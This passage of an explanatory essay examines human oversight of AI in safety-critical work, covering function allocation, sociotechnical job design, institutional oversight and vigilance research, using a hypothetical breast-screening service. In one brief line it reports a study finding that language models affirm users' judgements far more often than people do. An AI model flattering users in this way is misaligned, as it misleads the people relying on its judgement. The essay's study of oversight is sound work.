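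Their hypothetical example is an ambulance service with one call about a broken leg and another about a heart attack. The software assigns the nearest ambulance with first-aiders to the leg and the nearest crew trained in resuscitation to the heart attack. A dispatcher notices that the first-aiders are closer to the heart attack than the other crew and, on a quiet day, sends both ambulances there. Later, a driver finds the road blocked and cuts across a golf course, and the software plans a new route from the driver's current position. Nobody assigned route planning to the driver in advance. The arrangement works because the dispatcher can depart from the software's plan and the software treats the driver's detour as a new starting point instead of an error.

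Some evidence for this comes from military transport. Naikar and colleagues cite a study by Roth and others in which a computer's proposed schedules were usually obsolete, partly because the commander's priorities had changed. Planners who could adjust the computer's settings and add their own schedules considered a wider range of schedules than they might have alone. The usual levels of automation don't describe this arrangement well, because they assume that the computer's options are worth choosing from.

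Designers have used parts of cognitive work analysis successfully, for example to design the teams aboard maritime surveillance aircraft. However, Naikar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the method works for human-AI systems that reorganise themselves, and that analysing a whole organisation may take more effort than a project can spare. The effort is easier to justify for ambulance dispatch than for breast screening, where the work is more routine and the same letters go out at six every day.

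### Designs for control rooms

*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes possible designs worked out with the operators of European power grids, railways and air traffic. In the grid design, an assistant recommends ways to relieve an overloaded line and learns from the operator's responses. Each decision has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the remedy takes to work. If a line will disconnect itself at 14:30 and the remedy takes ten minutes, the operator has until 14:20 to decide.

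Mussi and colleagues combine two methods to decide what appears on the operator's screen and when. Ecological Interface Design displays the limits that any action must respect, whether a person or a machine takes it. The Joint Control Framework puts the activities of people and machines on a timeline, which indicates when each piece of information is needed. Mussi and colleagues admit that there is no general procedure for designing such systems yet.

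The railways are considering two arrangements. In one, a dispatcher and a software assistant both propose changes to the timetable and check each other's proposals. In the other, the software reschedules the trains by itself, and supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains get priority. *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) addresses highly autonomous systems of the second kind. Their supervisors remain responsible for decisions they no longer make and may not understand. The common remedy is to provide explanations of the software's decisions.

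Dettling and colleagues argue that explanations alone don't fix this. People may still be unable to reconstruct the software's reasoning, and even with a perfectly clear explanation, the supervisor is still only accepting or rejecting the software's decision. Dettling and colleagues would change the supervisor's role by replacing one large system with many small ones, which they call interpretable primitives, a term from Wahde and Virgolin. Each primitive does one limited job on its own, in a way that a person can easily follow. The dispatcher sets the strategy and priorities and decides which primitives to use.

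To find suitable primitives, the designer interviews or observes dispatchers and arranges their goals and tasks in a hierarchy. The designer starts with the smallest subtasks and rates each as low, medium or high on three criteria: whether its purpose is clear, whether a person can trace how it reaches a result, and whether it is a sensible size. If a subtask fails, the designer tries the next level up. "Select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor primitive because it bundles several actions and trade-offs. "Identify trains affected by the disruption" at a given place and time is a good one because the rule is to include every train whose route crosses that section of track in that period.

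Dettling and colleagues have not yet built or tested such a system. The idea seems to suit dispatching, which people already break into steps, better than reading mammograms. Nobody can write down the steps the best image-reading software uses to recognise a tumour, so a screening service that required traceable steps would probably have to accept less accurate software. Bainbridge accepted that kind of trade-off for process plants, but in screening it could lead to missed cancers.

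### Teammate or tool?

Much of this research calls the machine a teammate, though the term is disputed. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 experiments and other empirical studies of human-AI teaming in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*. They argue that people should treat AI as a genuine teammate rather than a tool. They conclude that teaming works best when people can form accurate expectations of the AI, adjust how much they delegate during the task, and use what the AI shows them to judge how much to rely on it. The review did not formally grade the quality of the studies, many of which used games, so it is a better guide to what researchers have examined than to how much teaming improves safety.

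The US National Academies' report on human-AI teaming (2022) is more cautious. According to Naikar and colleagues, it refers to teams without attributing human-like qualities to machines or equating them with people.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the metaphor in *Human-Centered AI* (2022). He argues that it encourages designers to imitate people instead of building tools that do what people cannot, and that it blurs the responsibility of the people who make and use the machine. He also denies that more automation must mean less human control. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still frames the picture and chooses the moment, and can change the settings.

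Whether software is called a tool or a teammate matters little for most design decisions. Shneiderman's tools and Johnson's teammates both have to be visible, predictable and easy to redirect, and a tool can also warn people, as a smoke alarm does. The two sides differ more over negotiating goals. Suppose the reading room has a backlog and the screening software proposes raising the cut-off to clear more images. A good teammate might suggest this. But the cut-off determines how many cancers the service will miss, and a manager who accepts the proposal on a busy afternoon has let the software shape a decision for which the service is accountable. Shneiderman's caution seems right here, at least until somebody has checked how the change would affect missed cancers.

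### The reply from the first view

Defenders of allocation reply that someone must still decide who does what. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (published online in 2011), De Winter and Dodou call this one of the most essential activities in human-factors research.

The second view's own methods still require designers to decide which tasks go to the person and which to the machine. Every interdependence table has a column for the performer. Cognitive work analysis addresses this question at its fourth step, and Naikar and colleagues point out that nobody can consider how a joint system is organised without at some stage treating people and machines as separate parts. Mussi and colleagues call for a deliberate and systematic allocation of functions, provided that the person's share adds up to a meaningful role. Dekker and Woods's advice to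 abandon the question altogether has therefore not proved workable in design practice.

Their criticism of substitution still applies because it concerns what the comparison leaves out. The woman with the lump would still get a normal letter if the work were divided by comparing reading accuracy alone. The fuller version of the first view, which checks workload and situation awareness before dividing the work, might catch the mistake, but only if somebody thought to ask what the radiographer knows.

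## Third view: design the whole job, not only the contact with the machine

A tick box for lumps and a clear list of outgoing letters would help a radiologist supervise the screening software, but she also needs time to use them, colleagues to ask about an odd case, and feedback on whether she was right. People who hold the third view therefore start from the whole job, and they take much of their theory from studies of coal mining. They expect someone whose work is dull, isolated or confusing to supervise badly even with a good screen.

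### The coal face

In the late 1940s, productivity in Britain's coal mines was not keeping up with the spread of machinery. Men were leaving for factory work, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) links these problems to how mechanisation had reorganised the work. Small groups of miners had once been responsible for the whole cycle of getting coal. The mechanised "longwall" method used much larger teams and gave each man a single task, so officials had to coordinate the tasks from outside.

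Ken Bamforth, a former miner training as a researcher at the Tavistock Institute in London, went back to his old pit in Yorkshire and found that men in a new seam had revived the older way of working at a higher level of mechanisation. Groups swapped roles and shifts and largely ran themselves. Absence was low, accidents were rare and output was high. Bamforth and Eric Trist published their study of mechanised mining in 1951. Trist concluded that engineers were wrong to assume that a technology allows only one way of organising the people who use it.

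Researchers drew the principle of joint optimisation from this. A workplace has a technical system (the equipment and methods) and a social system (the people and how they divide and coordinate the work), and its results depend on how well the two fit. A designer who perfects the equipment first and then fits people around it may produce a worse mine than one who designs both together.

The Tavistock group later tested the idea on two coal faces with the same cutting technology and similar geology. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared a conventional face with a "composite" one, where the men had several skills, rotated between tasks and shared their pay equally.

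| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 38 men in 14 separately paid groups | 41 men in one group |
| Main tasks per man, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Work cycles behind schedule when the filling shift ended | 69% | 5% |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

On the conventional face, the men who undercut the coal were paid by the yard, so they did not mind leaving coal behind for the next group to dig out. About a quarter of all working time went on extra work that one group had made for another. Nobody objected much, because the extra work was paid too. The same can happen with an AI system. If a supplier's contract rewards it only for finding cancers, it has a strong incentive to make the software mark anything doubtful, and the radiologists will spend their time dismissing false marks.

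The comparison covered one face of each kind, and Trist and colleagues claimed to have established only the direction of the difference, not its size. Pay could also explain the difference, since 42% of what the composite team could earn depended on its total output. A second comparison, between two neighbouring composite faces with the same pay agreement, deals with that problem better. On one of these faces, the men had drifted into sticking to a single main task. When the seam deteriorated and the work became heavier, one-day absences doubled on that face but did not change on the face where men kept rotating. The fully rotating team also consistently got out 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. The teams had chosen their own members, so differences between the men may still have contributed to these results.

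### Principles for a supervising job

*The story of socio-technical design* (Mumford, 2006) sets out nine design principles that Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, published in 1976. One is that the group that encounters a deviation should control it, as close as possible to where it starts. In the screening service, the radiographers at a clinic may be the first to notice that a new X-ray machine is producing odd images. If only the supplier's helpdesk can suspend automatic clearing, letters will keep going out while the clinic waits for it to act. Under Cherns's principle, the clinic could suspend clearing for its own machine.

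Cherns also wanted information to go first to the people who need it to act. The radiologists would therefore see the weekly count of cleared images before the governance committee did. Another of his principles is that the organisation must support the behaviour it asks for. A manager who wants careful checking but ranks radiologists by images per hour breaks this principle, as does one who blames a radiologist for holding back a letter that turned out to be correct.

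People should also have whole tasks. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, applies this to AI and says a complete task includes preparation, planning, execution and control. He warns against leaving people with only marginal tasks, the arrangement Bainbridge found in process plants. For the radiologists, a whole task might mean helping to choose the cut-off score, reading images, reviewing some of the cleared ones and learning what happened to the women afterwards.

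Chris Clegg, who restated the sociotechnical principles in 2000, agreed with the second view that changing one part of a system affects the rest. In the screening service, new software also affects the rota and the recall meeting, and whoever buys it should plan for those changes before it arrives.

### The SMART model

Cherns's list includes little about how a job affects the person doing it, which psychologists had been studying separately. In 1976, Hackman and Oldham's job-characteristics model explained motivation by features of the work: how many skills it uses, whether it forms a recognisable whole, whether it matters to anyone, how much freedom it allows and whether it shows people how well they are doing. In Karasek's demand-control model of stress (1979), heavy demands do more harm to people who have little say over how to meet them.

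In 2024, Parker and Knight combined these and other theories in the SMART model, whose letters stand for five characteristics of good work. Stimulating work has variety and problems to solve. Mastery means that people understand their role, see how it fits into the wider process and find out how well they are doing. Autonomous work gives them some control over timing, methods and decisions. Relational work gives them contact with colleagues and a sense of helping someone. Tolerable work does not overload them or make conflicting demands.

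Passive monitoring can do badly on all five. The person who monitors the cleared half of the mammograms sees almost only normal images, rarely learns whether she missed a cancer, has little to decide and works alone. If she also has a full clinic that afternoon, the job may not be tolerable either.

### Technology leaves a choice

The same software can lead to quite different jobs, according to *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond* (Parker and Grote, 2020). The paper cites a 1986 study by Barley of two hospitals that introduced CT scanners. In one, the technologists who ran the scanners gained influence, while in the other the radiologists remained more central.

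Another of their examples is a surgical robot that at first left the scrub nurses with little to do except lay out instruments and clean up. A frustrated junior doctor then asked a senior nurse to assist at the patient's side so that he could work at the robot's console. She became good at it and pressed for more tasks, and the nurses ended up, without anyone having planned it, with a larger role than before the robot arrived. Parker and Grote argue that the hospital could have considered such roles from the start, and that organisations seldom do.

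Parker and Grote propose four kinds of intervention. Organisations should design jobs at the same time as they choose and introduce the technology, so the screening service would decide who reviews cleared images, and when, before the software goes live. Developers and buyers should shape the technology around people. For example, the service could buy only software that lets its staff change the cut-off and see what has been cleared. Governments should use policy and regulation to protect the quality of work. Education should not only help employees cope with new tools but also teach managers and engineers to design work, because research suggests that they do not create varied, responsible jobs by instinct.

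### Twelve people check an AI grader

Faas and colleagues (2025) studied what this could mean for people who oversee AI. They held four workshops, each with three people who had experience grading in computer science or psychology. A language model had graded 82 answers to test questions, and the participants had 20 minutes to check its grades, or about 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a human to oversee the system.

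Most participants began by regrading the answers themselves and comparing the results. They soon realised that they could not finish, and that the AI was saving them no work. "You still had to read everything", one complained. They described feeling frustrated, bored, tired or useless. One searched the answers with full marks for any the AI had graded too generously, and felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and enjoyed the task more than the rest of the group.

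The researchers identified four requirements from these discussions. Participants wanted to understand their role, understand what the AI was good at and how it reached its grades, contribute something meaningful, and talk to other people doing the same work. Some also wanted to discuss cases with the AI. The groups then made paper prototypes of a better interface. Faas and colleagues used the SMART model to turn the results into twelve considerations for designers.

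| Characteristic | What designers should consider | An idea from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; meaningful contribution | A separate area for students close to failing |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding one's role; feedback | Statistics that show the effect of a correction |
| Autonomous | Choice of timing; choice of method | Ways to sort and group the answers |
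| Relational | Contact with peers; with the people affected; with the AI | A board for sharing odd or funny answers |
| Tolerable | Manageable demands; no conflict between roles | A request for the AI to regrade, instead of regrading by hand |

Faas and colleagues present these as considerations rather than rules because they can conflict. For example, a count of unchecked answers gives people feedback, but it may lead them to go back to checking everything.

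### Four changes to the screening service

Understanding one's role would change the screen for the cleared half of the images. Radiologists have spent their careers reading mammograms, so they may slip into reading every cleared image, as the graders slipped into grading. Reading all 10,000 even once would take 167 hours a year at the guideline pace, half the time the software saves. Two of the workshop groups dealt with this tendency by leaving out the button for accepting or rejecting each test. The service could do the same, showing the radiologist figures for each clinic and X-ray machine and giving her only one control, to hold a letter. However, the service would then have no record of which images she had looked at.

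Feedback is a harder problem. Reviewing a random tenth of the cleared images would turn up only about 0.6 missed cancers a year. Each of the six radiologists would have a chance to catch one about every ten years, which is far too rare to learn from. But most missed cancers will come to light later, and the service could then find the original images and show them to all six radiologists.

A monthly meeting would suit this and would also meet the wish for contact with peers. The radiologists could also discuss letters they had held and marks that had puzzled them, and might discover that several odd cases came from the same clinic. Meeting for an hour a month would take 72 hours a year of their combined time.

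Choice of method would let the radiologists decide which cleared images to review. They might pick those from a newly installed machine, or from women whose earlier surgery makes the images hard to interpret. This is risky because some of the workshop participants had considered concentrating on the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. The service could leave half of the 1,000 reviews to the radiologists' judgement and draw the other half at random.

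### Does a poor job make for poor oversight?

The third view assumes that a poor job makes people bored or discouraged, that they then check less carefully, and that more of the machine's errors get through as a result. The first of these claims is well supported. Parker and Grote cite reviews and meta-analyses that link autonomy, variety and social support to motivation and job satisfaction, and also link autonomy to better performance. However, most of that research concerns ordinary jobs, and the coal miners were cutting and shovelling rather than watching for rare mistakes.

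A 1990 study by Wall and colleagues, which Parker and Grote describe, comes closer. It compared "specialist control", where operators only monitored automated manufacturing machines and specialists dealt with any problems, with "operator control", where operators could deal with the problems themselves. Operator control led to better system performance and higher well-being, especially in systems where things often went wrong. This is good evidence that giving someone only monitoring to do can be bad job design. But screening software seldom fails in a way that anyone notices, so operator control could bring less benefit there.

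The result also does not show that motivation was the reason. Operators who fix a fault on the spot save time however motivated they are, and they learn about the machine in the process. Parker and Grote also report a case in which an attempt to give operators of complex technology more power failed at first, then succeeded once the operators received feedback that increased their knowledge. Greater knowledge may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of motivation.

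The workshops recorded how twelve people felt after 20 minutes of an unfamiliar task, but did not measure whether the bored ones missed more errors. Faas and colleagues link job satisfaction to oversight by argument. Sterz and colleagues require supervisors to have fitting intentions, and Faas and colleagues suggest that a satisfying job could make such intentions more likely. They also call for studies of how each consideration affects people's satisfaction and psychological states. The tutors who reviewed AI conversations for three months provide better evidence of how such work feels in a real job.

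A more satisfying job can make oversight worse. The participant who enjoyed looking for wrongly failed students thought extra points did no harm, and so had little reason to look for answers the AI had marked too generously. Similarly, a radiologist who looked only for missed cancers would overlook needless recalls. Some groups wanted the AI to appear as a friendly colleague, in one case a dancing penguin, and Faas and colleagues warn that this could lead to bias and over-reliance. Herrmann writes that organisations can either use only AI that has proved highly reliable or accept less reliable AI under strict human oversight, which keeps people's knowledge in use. The second option may give radiologists a better job, but it would be hard to defend to a patient if more reliable software were available.

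Telling the radiologist that her work matters may motivate her, but it will not remove the half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge described. Shorter sessions and a mixture of tasks might help, because they change what she has to attend to. The case for redesigning jobs is therefore stronger when the change gives supervisors time, knowledge or the power to act than when it only makes the work more pleasant.

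### Will employers pay for it?

Many employers have not designed jobs this way. Firms took up sociotechnical methods in the 1970s, but Mumford describes how most dropped them in the harsher economy of the 1980s and 1990s, when they turned to lean production, downsizing and cost cutting. Few of the earlier experiments had lasting success, and companies came to see bureaucracy as safer.

A better job does not always cost more. The composite coal face needed two officials to run the shifts instead of three, and its price list for pay had seven items, compared with 170 on the conventional face. Even so, management and the union took a year to negotiate the arrangement, and Trist and colleagues thought the talks might have collapsed without support from higher management. Managers had to give up their usual controls over the men, and saving on wages did not make that easier.

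The screening service also seems to have time for the monthly meeting and the 1,000 extra readings. Together they would take about 89 of the 333 reading hours that the software saves, leaving almost three-quarters of the saving. This estimate leaves out the time needed to trace missed cancers and train people, and it assumes that the managers have not already promised all 333 hours to other clinics.

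Showing what the 89 hours achieve is harder. A mine manager could count the extra coal every day. A hospital manager sees the meeting on the rota each month, but its benefits are harder to see, because they are a few cancers found earlier or a software fault that never became serious. Herrmann accepts that managers will need convincing that the extra organisational work is worthwhile, and thinks the case is stronger in companies that want continuous improvement. A service that bought its software to cope with a shortage of radiologists may only be interested in the radiologist hours it saves.

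This is one reason to take Parker and Grote's call for regulation seriously. They observe that new technology usually benefits employers more than employees, because employers have more power. The European Union's AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. An employer could try to meet such a requirement just by assigning someone to supervise, so rules meant to improve supervision would also have to cover the time, information and authority that person is given.

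## Fourth view: do not rest safety on the individual supervisor

People who hold the fourth view would not count on supervisors to catch the system's errors, even if the law guaranteed every supervisor enough time, information and authority. They want the organisation to prove the system is safe enough to use before asking anyone to watch it. Many of them are legal scholars or social scientists, and much of their work concerns governments, which often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to check its output.

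### What the rules ask of people

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty of them restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the European Union's data-protection law does. An agency can get around such a rule by having an employee approve every result without reading it. Fourteen stress that officials are free to depart from the machine's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight, which mostly means that the person can override the system, understands how it works and weighs the rest of the evidence.

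Green argues that people seldom do any of this well. In London, police officers who checked matches from a live facial-recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several American jurisdictions override risk scores, but often to detain defendants who would have been released based on their scores. Explaining the system's output is a common remedy, but it can lead people to trust bad advice more.

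Part of Green's argument doesn't depend on experiments. If officials want overrides because they doubt an algorithm's accuracy, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it. If it ignores something important, they should change it to take that into account. Leaving either problem to the person who checks the output doesn't fix the algorithm. In the Loomis case of 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program's score for the risk of reoffending, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it changes no sentences, and that if it does change some, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

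Having a human supervisor can also shield those who chose the system from blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match. All three companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had earlier admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective, since they put a tool with that record into use. He adds that even perfect checking would not make such a system acceptable, because critics object to the surveillance itself. That last point matters little for breast screening, where the main worry is missed cancers.

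Green uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. His evidence therefore counts most against the compulsory sign-off that Baum and Laux call a gate, and is less relevant to someone who audits a system or can switch it off.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names the kind of blame that fell on the Detroit detective. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

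One of her cases is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Uber had put a safety driver at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted the driver 0.2 seconds before the collision. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

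The driver may well have been at fault too, since police said she had been streaming a television show. But Elish questions whether anyone should have given her that role, because researchers already knew that people cope badly when they suddenly have to take over. The driver's lapse was on video, while the decision to disable the brakes became public only two months later, in an official report.

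Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and by the time the public heard of it, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. Her evidence comes from a handful of famous cases and their coverage, mostly in the American press, so it shows how blame can shift but not how often.

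### Nine reasons to put a person there

A supervisor may also fail because nobody has decided what her role is for. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine reasons lawmakers might want a person involved in an algorithm's decision. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Role | What the person is there to do | In the screening service |
|---|---|---|
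| Corrective | Fix wrong, unsuitable or biased results | Hold a normal letter because an image looks suspicious |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Suspend automatic clearing |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Explain a recall to the woman |
| Dignitary | Spare people a purely automated decision | Read the images of anyone who asks for a human reader |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Sign the day's list of letters |
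| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | Appear in the hospital's AI policy |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Delay the letters until someone has seen the list |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job for a person | Retain a reading post |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | Record a lump that a woman reports |

These roles need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains decisions must understand them but doesn't have to be able to change them. Someone who is there only to take the blame doesn't need to understand the decisions or be able to change them.

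One person often holds several of these roles, which can conflict. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm's risk score before they prescribe opioids. The supplier insists that the doctor decides, which gives her a corrective role. But she risks prosecution if she prescribes to a patient with a high score, so she has a strong reason not to override it.

Crootof and colleagues also warn that professions may present a wish to protect jobs as a concern about errors. If lawmakers accept that argument at face value, they may never consider requiring better software instead. Both aims appear in current legislation. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes a wave of American bills that continued into 2026, and reports that unions regard such provisions as vital protection against job losses.

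The three lawyers disagree about how useful human review is, but they agree that lawmakers should name the human's role first and then regulate the person and the machine together. They criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act for dividing duties between the companies that build systems and the organisations that use them, which left nobody responsible for the combination. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, still find that the duties to prevent automation bias are divided unevenly between the two groups.

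### Making the organisation prove its case

Green's alternative is institutional oversight. It reverses the burden of proof, so an agency has to assume that human supervision will not work until it has evidence that it does. The agency would go through these steps:

1. Rule out uses that would be unacceptable however accurate the system was. Green puts police facial recognition in this group.
2. Ask how much discretion the decision requires and how far the algorithm has earned trust through open, rigorous tests. The more serious an error would be, the stronger the evidence has to be.
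3. Test people and the algorithm together, first with laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would do the work.
4. Publish the results and obtain approval from the public or an elected body. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval for surveillance technology.
5. Keep monitoring after the launch, for example by checking whether staff override the system more often for one racial group than another.

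In the second step, Green would let the algorithm make most of the decisions if they need little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. He warns that too much human involvement could make these decisions worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. They should also decide alone in the mixed cases, unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

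The length of the tests matters. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people who received direct answers from an AI system relied on it more over time, and then missed even obvious errors. A one-day trial with alert volunteers could therefore make supervision look better than it will be after six months. The later audits could follow the model of American railway rules, which require companies to record their assumptions about human performance in a form they can compare with experience once the trains are running.

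The auditors and supervisors are fallible too. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and wants institutions to plan for this, as democracies do with officeholders. For example, a hospital could give the manager who promised savings from the software no role in auditing the cancers it missed.

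### The people around the loop

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, agrees that individual supervisors are unreliable but seeks the remedy in their working relationships. Drawing on research in radiology, policing and other fields, she argues that professional expertise develops through working with other people rather than being fixed in the individual.

Banks discusses supervisors' relationships with one another, with developers and with the people whom the decisions affect. Colleagues matter because a risk score that looks certain can stop a professional from asking for a second opinion. Chatbots may make this worse. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the more affirming models. Developers need professionals to help select data and monitor the system, and they need to observe professionals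 at work instead of only interviewing experts.

The third view gave similar advice about contact with peers, but Faas and colleagues wanted such contact partly because it makes the job better, whereas Banks thinks supervisors can't recognise errors well without it. Her essay supports this with research on expertise in general, but it does not compare the errors that well-connected and isolated supervisors catch.

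### Taking the person out of the moment

Another group would remove people from real-time decisions. The designer first sets the conditions under which the machine may work alone, and the machine keeps checking whether they hold. If they no longer hold, it enters a safe state and then alerts a person to help. Crootof and colleagues mention two such states, stopping and returning home, along with a recorder that preserves evidence. The person can then take her time because the machine is already safe. Elish reports that Google's self-driving car project gave up on having a driver take over in difficult moments because it could not reasonably solve the takeover problem. Robotaxi companies now use remote staff to help cars that get stuck.

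*How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) proposes involving people only when a decision is appealed. KMWorld's *Humans in Loops Flows and Dialogues* argues more generally that nobody should be in the loop if their presence makes the system less accurate, and suggests that this might one day apply to diagnosing some cancers.

Appeals rely on people to object after the harm has happened, a weakness that Green finds in existing laws. Many people don't know they can object. A woman wrongly told she doesn't have cancer has no reason to appeal until she notices a symptom, and by then the cancer has had time to grow.

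### The reply from the other three views

Institutions also depend on someone noticing a failure and acting on it. A bored or hurried auditor can miss an odd figure just as a bored radiologist can miss a shadow. Managers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage set off the 1979 accident, and they kept the reactor running. Even if responsibility moves upwards, somebody still needs the time, knowledge and power to act, and the job designers are trying to provide these.

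Individual reviewers do sometimes catch errors. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a risk-scoring program's mistakes. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole difference. Both sides can use the 44% figure, because the review was better than none but still left too many accusations wrong to justify keeping the system.

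Aviation is a more encouraging example. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* argues that airlines have reduced similar problems by teaching pilots how automation fails and encouraging them to fly by hand now and then.

Not every machine can stop safely, either. An airliner over the ocean cannot stop while its pilots wait for advice. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot could not work without them and disconnected. The pilots raised the nose when they needed to lower it, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. A machine that can shut down may still need intervention afterward. At Three Mile Island, the reactor stopped automatically, but its core still had to be cooled.

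Flight 447 is also a difficult case for anyone who relies on institutional approval. Elish points out that the autopilot had worked correctly by its certification standards, which covered the software but not how pilots and software would behave together. Green's third step would close that gap, provided the testers included a sensor failure.

### Where the doubters and the job designers agree

Few of the doubters want to abolish supervision. Spatola calls much of it "procedural theater", but he also wants tasks that leave time for scrutiny, training in how people make decisions, and override rights that work in practice. These proposals are in line with the job designers' views. Green sees promise in asking people for their own judgement before they see the machine's. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the AI Act, calls oversight a necessary safeguard that rests on mistaken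 assumptions about the people who provide it.

The job designers do not leave everything to the front-line supervisor either. Gaube and colleagues add a safety officer and a governance committee alongside the radiologist. The tick box for lumps, which came out of the second view's method, is what Green recommends when an algorithm ignores something important. It changes the system instead of relying on a radiologist to notice the omission.

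Green and the job designers still disagree about what to do when a test shows that supervisors miss most of the errors. Job designers would be inclined to redesign the work and try again, perhaps while the system is running. Green would keep the system out of use until the supervision passes the test. His rule seems better when harms take a long time to appear, because a service cannot learn quickly from missed cancers that are found a year later. It is harder to defend where the present service is failing people, for example by making women wait months for a result, because keeping the software out then also does harm.

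### The screening service has to justify itself

Finding cancer in an image is mostly prediction and needs little discretion, so Green's scheme could let trustworthy software do most of it. The service could test whether the software is trustworthy by running it on old examinations, which wouldn't affect anyone's care. One year's records contain 126 cancers. If six of them scored in the lower half, the true share of cancers scoring there could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%, or about 3 to 13 women a year. Five years of records, with 630 cancers, would narrow the range to roughly 3% to 7%. Radiologists found all these cancers, so each one the software cleared would be a new miss, although the software might find others they overlooked.

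The managers would also have to test the supervision. Suppose they rely on the radiologist who can hold letters until six, and they add old images of known cancers to her list. If she opens only a random tenth of the list, she will miss about nine in ten of the test images, however well she reads. The managers therefore can't present her veto as the safeguard. They have to justify automatic clearing by the software's own record, or have the software clear fewer images.

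Otherwise she could become the service's "moral crumple zone", the person blamed for a failure she had little control over. When one of those cancers is found, the log will show that she had the list and let the letter go out. The service could prevent this by stating in advance that whoever approved the cut-off is responsible for cancers in images that nobody was assigned to read. The letters could also tell women that only software had read their images, and whom to call if they notice a symptom.

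An organisation can easily find some faults that an individual would almost never notice. Suppose a clinic screens eight women each working day, and the software normally clears four of them. A fault in the X-ray machine raises the share it clears from 50% to 65%, so about one extra woman a day gets a normal letter. A radiologist is unlikely to notice. But over 20 working days the software clears 104 of the 160 women instead of about 80, and chance alone would rarely take the total above 93. A monthly count with a fixed limit would catch the fault, as long as someone is responsible for checking it and has the authority to suspend clearing.

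Unlike Flight 447, the service can stop safely. If it suspends automatic clearing everywhere, about 40 more examinations a day go to two readers, which adds 80 minutes of reading at the guideline pace and may delay some letters by a day. That works only if the hospital has kept enough radiologists for this. If it cut radiologists' hours when it bought the software, every suspension will create a backlog, and managers will face pressure to resume clearing before anyone has found the fault.

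## Can a person watch a reliable system and catch its rare failures?

A radiologist who opens a tenth of the cleared images will miss most of the cancers among them, because she never sees those images. If she checked every image instead, she would have to stay alert through 10,000 of them to find about six with cancer. Psychologists have studied this kind of task since the Second World War, and their results are mostly discouraging. But the results come mainly from laboratories, and researchers disagree about how far they apply to trained people in real jobs.

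### Two hours with a clock hand

The Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed echoes. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, simulated their job with a tedious task and published the results in 1948. In a two-hour session, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps, one a second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later one. Those who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge described goes back to this work.

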